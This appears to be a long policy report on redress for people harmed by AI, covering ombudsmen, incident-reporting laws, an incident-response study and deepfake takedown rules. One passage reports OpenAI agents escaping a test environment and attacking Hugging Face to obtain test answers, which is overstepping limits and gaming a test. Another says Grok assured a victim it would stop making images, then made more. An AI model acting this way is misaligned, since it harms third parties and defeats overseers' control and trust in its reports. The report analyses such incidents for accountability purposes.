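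Defenders of procedural justice can reply that it requires more than courtesy. Leventhal's rules also require accuracy and the correction of mistakes, and a company that is merely polite breaks both. Giving people a say can also improve decisions. If the Fargo police had asked Lipps for her side of the story before seeking a warrant, they might have learned about her bank records sooner. And people are not so easily fooled by politeness, since the outcome strongly affected how ombudsman users viewed the procedure.

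These replies show that fair procedures and correct decisions can go together, but not that they always do. People can tell whether an official listened to them much more easily than whether the official weighed the evidence correctly, so a company may earn trust it doesn't deserve. To guard against this, the company should have someone independent recheck a random sample of closed complaints, including those nobody appealed.

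Having a say can also make people more dissatisfied. The psychologist Robert Folger found in 1977 that voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. But in a 1979 experiment, he and his colleagues found that when participants learned that a peer also considered the outcome unfair, those who had been allowed a say were more dissatisfied than those who had not. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

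Lind and Tyler considered the effect rare and thought it appeared mainly when people already had grounds to suspect the procedure. That is less reassuring for an online platform than for a well-run court, because users can easily compare rejections and many already suspect that nobody reads their appeals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a second look adds legitimacy only if it is "more than theatrical", which requires reviewers to have the information they need, including information about the model where relevant. A company that has already made a final decision should not invite comments as though they could change it.

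### The UN's eight criteria

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what companies and governments should do about harm that businesses cause. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for a good grievance mechanism outside the courts. The last applies only to mechanisms at the level of the company or project.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence that it helps people accept decisions |
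|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust the channel, and it answers for its conduct | Strong link among ombudsman users, but partly circular |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help using it | Little; it mainly affects whether people complain |
| Predictable | Clear steps, timescales and possible outcomes | Moderate; ombudsman users were less willing to accept unexpected outcomes |
| Equitable | Complainants can get information, advice and expertise | Indirect; litigants liked having a lawyer speak for them |
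| Transparent | Parties learn about progress, and the public about performance | Mixed for explanations; untested here for published performance |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | None needed; this is a moral requirement |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons from complaints prevent further harm | Untested |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users help design it, and dialogue settles complaints | Mixed; litigants disliked talking freely with the other side |

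The first criterion is circular because it defines legitimacy partly as trust, which is what a designer hopes to produce. The ombudsman survey had a similar problem. Its scores for legitimacy and procedural fairness correlated at 0.95, so Creutzfeldt and Bradford could not treat them as separate.

Predictability has the clearest practical support. It costs a company little to tell complainants at the start how long each stage usually takes and which remedies are possible. But the evidence is only correlational, as nobody in these studies tested whether changing what complainants were told made them more accepting.

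Dialogue needs the most care. It may suit a village negotiating with a mine, a kind of dispute that companies often set up such mechanisms to handle. But a woman who wants a website to delete a fabricated image of her should not have to discuss it with the man who made it. Consulting users about the design, which is the other half of the criterion, does not carry this risk.

Rights-compatibility is valuable even though no survey could show that it makes people happier. It requires the organisation to examine the remedy itself, which guards against procedures that satisfy people but give them less than they deserve.

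### An AI ombudsman

Some reformers want an ombudsman specifically for AI. In a short proposal for Canada, Narayanan argues that the country's laws focus on how companies build AI and neglect what happens once people use it. Narayanan proposes clearer liability laws, an AI Ombudsperson Office to investigate complaints, and a national platform for reporting incidents.

The British evidence offers some support for an AI ombudsman. Ombudsmen are free to use, independent of the organisations they investigate, and able to alert regulators to problems that affect many people. An AI ombudsman could compare complaints to find patterns like the one at iTutorGroup. The surveys also suggest that well-trained people should handle first contact, rather than a chatbot or a junior clerk.

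The British study doesn't show that people would trust or accept an AI ombudsman. Barely half of the users were willing to accept their outcome, and the study had no comparison group of people who complained without an ombudsman. An ombudsman's powers also matter. British ombudsmen for private industries can make decisions that bind companies, while those for public services can only recommend, although they report that public bodies usually comply. An AI ombudsman would also need access to companies' systems, or it would face the same trade secrets that blocked the Houston teachers.

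A new office could also duplicate existing ones. People in Britain who are refused a bank loan on the basis of an algorithm's output can already go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handled more than two million initial enquiries and complaints in 2014. Hiring technical experts there may be quicker than sending these people to a separate AI office. The case for a new office is stronger for people no ombudsman covers, such as those whose faces appear in deepfakes made with a foreign company's app. But Creutzfeldt's surveys are least informative about this group, because every respondent had already found an ombudsman able to take their case.

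## Reporting AI incidents

People who report harm from an AI system usually want help with their own case, but most organisations that collect these reports want to learn how AI systems fail. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI for negligence after her son became emotionally attached to a chatbot and died by suicide. The table shows the routes outside court that might help a parent in her position.

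| Route | Who may file | What the report states | Who reads it | Deadline | What the family gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's report button or support desk | Mostly users | What the system did and why it was harmful | The company | Set by the company | Whatever the company chooses to offer |
| Public database | Anyone | What happened, when, and which system was involved | Editors, then the public | None | A public record |
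| Company's notice to an authority | Usually only the company | The incident and, in the EU, its likely cause | A regulator | From 24 hours to 15 days in most laws | Nothing directly |
| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Anyone | Why the person thinks someone broke the Act | A regulator | None | No right to a decision or payment |

### Report buttons and support desks

Most chatbots and image generators have a button for flagging a bad output, but only a user who is logged in and looking at the output can use it. A parent who doesn't have her child's password, or someone whose photograph a stranger has put into an image generator, has to look for a separate form or write to the support desk.

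*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting problems with AI, four of which cover a single AI company's products. Three of those four accept only vulnerabilities (weaknesses that could lead to harm), so they mainly suit security researchers. The fourth, OpenAI's "Report Content" form, accepts safety incidents. It has 12 to 15 fields, six to nine of them compulsory, and does not allow anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* found no arrangement for sharing these reports with other organisations or making them public.

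A bereaved family's most important evidence is often their child's conversation with the AI system. If it is not on the child's phone, the family has to ask the company for it, and the company may refuse to hand it over without a court order. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data. It does not cover the dead, but member states can make their own rules on this.

Even a customer with a simple claim may need help from outside the company. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline admitted the mistake and promised to update the chatbot, but refused to pay him the discount. He received about C$812 only after a small-claims tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot told him.

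Companies have their own reason to read reports, because automated monitors can miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operational faults. A monitor is even less likely to detect harm that happens away from the screen, such as a user's worsening depression.

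The public seems to want something better. BSI's *Contestability tool could enhance digital rights and built trust in AI* (2024) reports that 62% of 4,000 people surveyed in the UK, India, Germany and China wanted a standard way to flag concerns, issues or inaccuracies with AI tools. But it is easy to say yes to such a question, and the result does not show how many people would use such a system. BSI also sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in the result.

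Technical specialists, academics and consumer experts at BSI's workshops said that a reporting tool should use plain language and make clear who receives a report, who is liable and how soon the user can expect a response. They said reports should be confidential and assessed by someone independent. They also favoured joint claims, which would help people who cannot see from their own case that a system is biased.

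### Public databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which is independent of the AI companies. Its form has seven compulsory fields. Only three of the 12 forms, including this one, allow anonymous reports. To encourage submissions, the database ranks contributors on a leaderboard.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for AI incidents, so people whose cases journalists have not covered are unlikely to appear in it. The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them compulsory.

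These collections define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" as well as alleged harm, while the OECD's definition requires an actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. The AIAAIC Repository covers events that cause or could cause harm, but only once they become public. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself but he did not, the event could therefore count as an incident in one collection and not in another.

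AI incident databases also have no agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many people. If a database recorded all of iTutorGroup's rejections as one incident, its total would be a poor measure of how many people AI had harmed, and dividing that total by an estimate of the number of people harmed would not give a reporting rate.

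None of these databases can make a company pay, apologise or change its product. An entry can still help a family indirectly, by leading a lawyer or journalist to similar cases. But some parents will not want a permanent public record of how their child died.

### Companies' duties to notify authorities

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The table compares the EU's reporting requirements with those in the two best-known state laws.

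| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
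| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Misuse or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
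| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100.

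Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

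Many older systems may be exempt even then. Under the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. New copies of an old system are also exempt. A company could therefore keep selling the same hiring software for years with no duty under Article 73 to report its failures. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

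When the duty applies, the provider reports to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether products are safe and lawful. Some reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, for example if the same company made both a chatbot and its underlying model. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the harmed person that a report exists.

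In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the template covers what went wrong and the probable cause, and leaves firm conclusions for a final report. The law firm Latham & Watkins says an indirect causal link is enough to require a report. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they are serious and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A report would probably not be required if biased software rejected one applicant, but might be if it rejected a few hundred.

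Garcia's case shows how heavily reporting duties depend on the kind of product. A companion chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act. But if the underlying model posed systemic risk, a death to which the chatbot contributed could be a serious incident under Article 55. A parent's letter to the support desk could then lead the company to notify the AI Office without the parent knowing. The death would probably not qualify under the state laws, since it involved no stolen weights or mass harm, and a chatbot that harms one user is not obviously out of its developer's control.

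The state laws can also miss a more dramatic failure. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report this attack. Three of the four triggers for mandatory reporting require actual harm on a larger scale than the attack caused. The fourth requires proof of deception that occurred outside a test designed to produce it and that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator may need the report before it can tell whether these conditions are met.

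OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the EU's rules covered it but may not cover the next one. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before release. MLex (2026) reports a debate over whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

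*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the reporting duty in Article 73 to every type of incident. This would reveal small harms that become serious when many people suffer them. It would also create more work for companies and for regulators, who might read each report less carefully. The wider duty would mostly inform regulators. A harmed person would benefit only if the regulator told her about the report or used it to obtain redress for her.

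### Complaints to authorities

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. This route is unusually open because complainants do not have to be customers or show that they were harmed. It could suit people who have no relationship with the company, such as those whose faces appear in deepfakes.

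Article 85 of the EU AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. It sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision or compensation. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, the authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

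Postponing the high-risk rules also leaves fewer breaches to complain about. Someone who thinks hiring software discriminated against her cannot yet rely on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. She may still have a claim under discrimination or data protection law, since Article 85 leaves other remedies open. People can already complain about practices that the Act currently bans.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for many of the best-known chatbots, so complaints about them may take longer. If a complainant writes to her national authority, it may have to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office should tell the authority within four months whether it will act, but this time limit does not give the complainant a right to a reply.

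California has a simpler form, though for a much narrower range of events. The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give developers and members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. Members of the public will rarely know the last of these. A bereaved parent could easily provide the date and description, but would have trouble explaining why one death met the legal definition.

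There do not yet seem to be any public counts of the reports these authorities received in 2026. The first may come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office's first report is due on 1 January 2027. As with a college's count of complaints, a low number would not prove safety. The law's narrow definition of an incident could also explain it.

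### What happened after 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues provide the best available evidence on what happens after an AI harm becomes publicly known. They took all 1,060 complete entries submitted to the AIAAIC Repository before December 2024. Three researchers reviewed the entries and identified 671 with a response more tangible than a public statement. They built a list of ten types of response from a random 200 of these, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for those types in the whole collection.

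| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Who did it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Punishment, such as a fine | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) |
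| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | The general public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

AI companies made public statements roughly nine times as often as they paid compensation. These statements included denials and justifications as well as apologies. Affected people appear mainly as plaintiffs or protesters, and hardly ever as people who helped decide on a remedy.

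According to the paper, 15% of incidents led to a remedy. This overstates what harmed people received, because it includes punishments such as fines, which usually go to the state. But it also appears to leave out the removal of content, which can matter more than money to someone shown in a fabricated image. (The paper's text lists removals under "remedy" but its table lists them under "reform", and the total for reform is too high unless it includes them.) Compensation, removals and recalls together account for at most 186 incidents, or 18%, and fewer if some incidents led to both compensation and a removal or recall.

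When people did receive money, the amounts varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. DoorDash, a delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices. A background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by inaccurate checks.

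These percentages are approximate. In the researchers' check against human labels on 200 incidents, GPT-4 Turbo was right about the response 87% of the time and about who was responsible 79% of the time. If the 13% error rate for responses also applied to compensation across the whole collection, the model would have mislabelled about 138 incidents, more than twice the 65 cases of compensation it found. The check does not show whether such errors would raise or lower the count.

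The collection also relies mainly on news reports. It misses confidential settlements, and some of the lawsuits were still open, so more people may have been paid than it shows. But it also misses harms that never made the news, whose victims had less public pressure on their side. The 6% is a share of incidents, not of people, so it doesn't measure how many of the people who use a given channel get compensation. Still, for compensation to be a normal result of a publicised AI harm, it would have to be several times more common than the study found.

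### How aviation separates learning from redress

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning other airlines.

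The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System still accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A reporter describes what went wrong and gives her name so that NASA's analysts can call her with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with her name on it, which serves as her receipt. If she broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards,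 publishes a monthly newsletter and keeps a public database of reports.

AI lacks most of the conditions that make this work:

- **A neutral recipient with official backing.** The AI Incident Database is independent, but no regulator promises leniency to people who report to it.
- **A reward for reporting.** Pilots gain protection from punishment. The Commission says only that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. SB 53 does protect some employees who raise concerns.
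- **Expert witnesses.** Pilots share a technical vocabulary and usually know which aircraft they were flying. Members of the public may not know that AI was involved, and Sidhu and colleagues find little work on helping them report.
- **Routine reports of near misses.** Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting these in AI.
- **A way to spread the lessons.** Organisations that receive reports of AI flaws rarely pass them on, so other companies can repeat a mistake, as TWA's crew did.

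Copying NASA's system would still not help someone like Garcia. The system pays no compensation, and most of its reporters are professionals describing mistakes that injured nobody. Injured passengers rely on separate rules. On international flights, a treaty makes airlines pay for death or injury up to a set amount, even if they were not at fault. Because passengers have this other way to get compensation, NASA can focus on learning from the reports. The EU withdrew its proposal to make AI damage claims easier, so many people harmed by AI have no comparable way to get compensation.

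### Flaw reports from outsiders

Outside researchers often find faults in AI systems before anyone is harmed. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed three changes to help them: a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared way to send reports to every company affected. These ideas come from software security, where researchers commonly tell a company about a weakness privately and give it time to fix the problem before publishing.

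The 2026 work turns part of this into a tool, also called FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. For example, a company may need to know which model version the person used and whether they reached it through a website or another firm's app.

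FLARE-AI is meant to suit both groups. The form starts with a few questions and then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are compulsory, and the full form has 17 to 30. Reporters can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have the system send it to several companies, databases and security organisations at once. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports and covers both past harm and possible future harm.

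The form also addresses a legal risk to the person reporting. Someone who discovers that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by saving one as evidence. Of the 12 existing forms, only the AI Incident Database's gave guidance on this. A warning at the start of the form could protect both the reporter and the person who opens the file.

Security researchers tested the design by reporting real flaws they had found, but the consultation included no comparable test with harmed members of the public. Longpre and colleagues also do not show that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. If it does, most of the benefit will go to future users. A dated report could also help an earlier victim prove in court that a company knew about a danger and did not fix it.

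A shared form could do more for victims if reporters could state on it whether they had been harmed and what they wanted done. The system that sends a technical report to several companies could then also send a victim's request to an organisation with the power to act on it, such as a data protection authority or an ombudsman. The request would still need its own case number and a deadline for a reply, because a company can fix the reported flaw and close its file without doing anything for the victim.

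## Getting intimate images taken down

A person who finds a fabricated nude image of herself online usually wants it deleted before more people see it, and an incident report won't get it removed. In the United States, she can use the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, Section 3 has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

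### Making a request

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 3. According to the FTC's (2026) warning letter to websites, the Act covers any public website, app or online service that mainly provides a forum for users' material, such as posts, messages, videos or games. It also covers sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Broadband and email providers are exempt but non-profits are not, according to the law firm guide *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that a company in another line of business may still have to comply for a single service, such as a photo-sharing app.

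A valid request has four parts, which the National Law Review summarises:

1. a signature from the person in the image, or from someone she has authorised;
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the image;
3. a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication;
4. her contact details.

A victim does not have to prove that the image is fake, name the person who posted it or hold an account with the platform, but she does have to know where the image is. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* notes that many deepfakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages that the victim can't see. The 48-hour deadline for removal also starts only when the platform receives a valid request, so a victim who forgets to sign hers may wait without knowing that the deadline hasn't started.

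The platform must, within 48 hours, remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A platform that fails to comply faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

The FTC also says that platforms should give each request an identifying number and tell the person whether they removed the image and, if not, why. In a separate post for businesses, the FTC (2026) suggests sending status updates. These are recommendations, whereas removal within 48 hours is a legal duty. A number would help the victim prove when she made her request and let the platform and the FTC follow one case from start to finish, which is not possible with New York's college records. On its *US Take It Down Act* page, X promises to notify people of the outcome but does not mention a request number.

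### Complaining to the FTC

The victim can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if the image is still up after 48 hours, or if the platform's request form is missing or broken. The FTC asks which platform is involved, where the image is and what happened when she tried to have it removed. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. She can choose how much to say about herself and can download a copy of the report.

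A complaint to the FTC, like a student's complaint to the Office for Civil Rights, is about how an organisation handled an earlier complaint, and it does little for the individual directly. The FTC tells victims that only platforms can remove the images. It uses reports to investigate platforms, but does not promise to decide each case or to reply by a certain date. Any penalty goes to the government, and the Act gives the victim no right to sue the platform. Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue the people responsible for sexual deepfakes. It has passed the Senate, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article on a small activist site.

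*Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, advice to companies from the law firm Reed Smith, argues that a single complaint is enough to establish a breach if it shows that someone made a valid removal request and the image is still online. Companies that believe this have a reason to act before the FTC contacts them.

The FTC has so far enforced the law mainly through warnings. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that just after the deadline, the agency sent warning letters to 12 websites that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The agency told the sites that its staff had found possible violations, including having no way to request removal, and asked them to reply within 48 hours.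 The letters are not formal findings that the sites broke the law.

By early December 2026 the FTC appeared to have published no count of complaints and announced no penalty under Section 3. In September it was still advising victims on how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). Without a count, nobody outside the agency can tell whether platforms are obeying the law, victims are not complaining, or complaints are waiting for an investigator.

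Some victims pay for help instead. In October the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics, which sold its services to victims of sextortion (threats to publish someone's intimate images unless the victim pays or does something else). The agency alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court has temporarily halted its activities. Indicator describes a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, which found that adverts for paid services can push platforms' own free removal forms down the search results.

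### The 2024 audit

The best evidence on how a platform handles these requests comes from before the Act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to create nude images of five fictional women. They checked that the faces matched no real person, then posted each image ten times on X, from ten new accounts. They reported 25 of the posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules forbid. They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

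| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the slowest about 25. X removed all copies of each woman's image within minutes of one another, so it may in effect have made five decisions, not 25. Even if so, chance alone would produce a five-to-none split less than 1% of the time.

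Li and colleagues conclude that victims need a dedicated federal law. The audit supports this, but it does not show that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline works, because the DMCA sets no number of hours. A copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a valid DMCA notice, whereas only the FTC can enforce the Take It Down Act against a platform. If X responded to copyright notices mainly because it feared lawsuits, the new Act may work less well than the audit suggests.

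The result may not apply to other websites either. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied real DMCA requests to remove intimate images and found that website hosts had removed only 4% of the reported URLs within 48 hours. Victims who were not protecting a business most often reported smaller websites. A legal duty seems to have much less effect on small sites whose operators don't expect to be sued.

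Copyright has always been a poor substitute for a privacy law. The person who took a photograph usually owns the copyright, so a victim often has no claim. X also gives the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image, who may be a violent former partner.

### What has been tested since

The audit, which the University of Michigan expected to appear at a conference in October 2026, describes how X behaved in 2024, so it doesn't show how X behaves under the Act. Nobody appears to have published a similar test since May 2026, although researchers could repeat the audit by submitting test complaints.

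Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on every platform except Apple's App Store. It could not find a form that people could use without logging in on five of the 16, including Apple's, though two of the five said they would offer one from 19 May. Bluesky listed deepfakes under "Adult content", where a distressed person might not think to look. Indicator did not test whether any platform removed an image.

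In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three websites where people share sexual deepfakes. In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and about a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading deepfake site, shut down. The researchers used posts about other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity each site would have had without these events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and they found no evidence of takedowns.

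On one site the rise began before either event, so the events cannot explain all of it. The data also end in September 2025, more than seven months before the removal duty began, so the study cannot show whether the 48-hour rule works. It suggests, however, that the threat of a law did not deter people who share deepfakes.

### When the platform's own AI makes the images

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could ask Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly on X. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, about 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% contained sexualised images of women, men or children.

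These estimates do not show how many images the Act would cover. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini would probably not qualify, even if she found it humiliating.

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, first tried to stop the images by asking Grok to remove a picture of her in a bikini. It replied that the post was "humorous", according to The American Bazaar. She says Grok later told her it would make no more such images, but then produced many more at users' request, including some based on a photograph of her at 14. People can easily mistake a chatbot's reply for a response from the company, even though no employee has seen the complaint. A safer design would send anyone who objects to an image straight to the removal form.

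St. Clair also complained to X's staff but said this "went nowhere", according to The News Minute's *Grok produces sexualized photos of women and minors for users on X*. X had no duty under the Act to respond because Section 3 would not take effect for another four months. The criminal provisions were in force, but they applied to people who posted explicit images, not to the platform. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after reports from X.

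On 14 January, after Britain, California and others had opened investigations, X blocked Grok from producing such images on its platform for both free and paying users. The block did not cover Grok's separate app and website, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. St. Clair sued xAI the next day, and xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. Ars Technica reports that victims who ask Grok to delete an image may have to bring any lawsuit in a court that Musk's company has chosen, which could limit their legal options.

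A victim can now report an explicit image through X's Take It Down form, and X has 48 hours to remove it. This is an improvement on January. But the request does not oblige X to stop Grok from making another image. If users generate 50 different images of her, she may have to find and report each one.

In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Under a state law on unfair trade practices, Oregon accuses the company of misrepresenting Grok's safety (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company says that users deliberately evaded its safeguards and that it promptly tightened them. Oregon wants it to give up any profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*), but this would not automatically compensate the people in the images.

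Reports can also fail after a company has passed them on. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the US, has said that more than 90% of the tips xAI sends it are unusable because they lack key information (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). A count of tips sent would make xAI look diligent, even though few of them could help a child.

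### Finding copies

A victim can also try to block an image before it spreads. StopNCII, a free service run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, lets an adult select an image on her own phone or computer and creates a fingerprint of it, called a hash. The service sends only the hash to participating platforms, as the FTC explains. The platforms compare it with the hashes of new uploads and block any that match. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of minors called Take It Down, the same name as the federal law.

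There are two main types of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is lighter than average and 0 for the rest, which gives a hash of 64 digits. Two pictures match if their hashes differ in no more than a set number of digits. The table uses invented figures and a limit of 8 differing digits.

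| New upload | Digits that differ, of 64 | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture in a smaller file | 2 | Yes |
| The same picture, cropped and mirrored | 27 | No |
| A new fake made from the same photo of her face | 31 | No |

Li and colleagues warn that people can get past such filters by editing an image and uploading it again. A newly generated fake gets past them even more easily because it is a different picture. Raising the limit to 31 would catch the new fake, but it would also block nearly half of all unrelated pictures, since these differ in about 32 of 64 digits on average.

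Software that recognises the victim's face could find new fakes of her. But it would have to scan everyone else's faces too, and it could mistake one person for another, as the software in Angela Lipps's case apparently did.

Section 3 only requires platforms to look for identical copies, which is the easiest part of the problem for AI-generated images. Hashing is optional, though the FTC recommends it. Even removing identical copies is more than X did in 2024. In a preliminary test, when Li and colleagues reported one copy of an image, X left the other copy up, even if the same account had posted both.

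### Banning the tool

The European Union has tried to prevent such images from being made. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, banned nudification apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85 of the Act.

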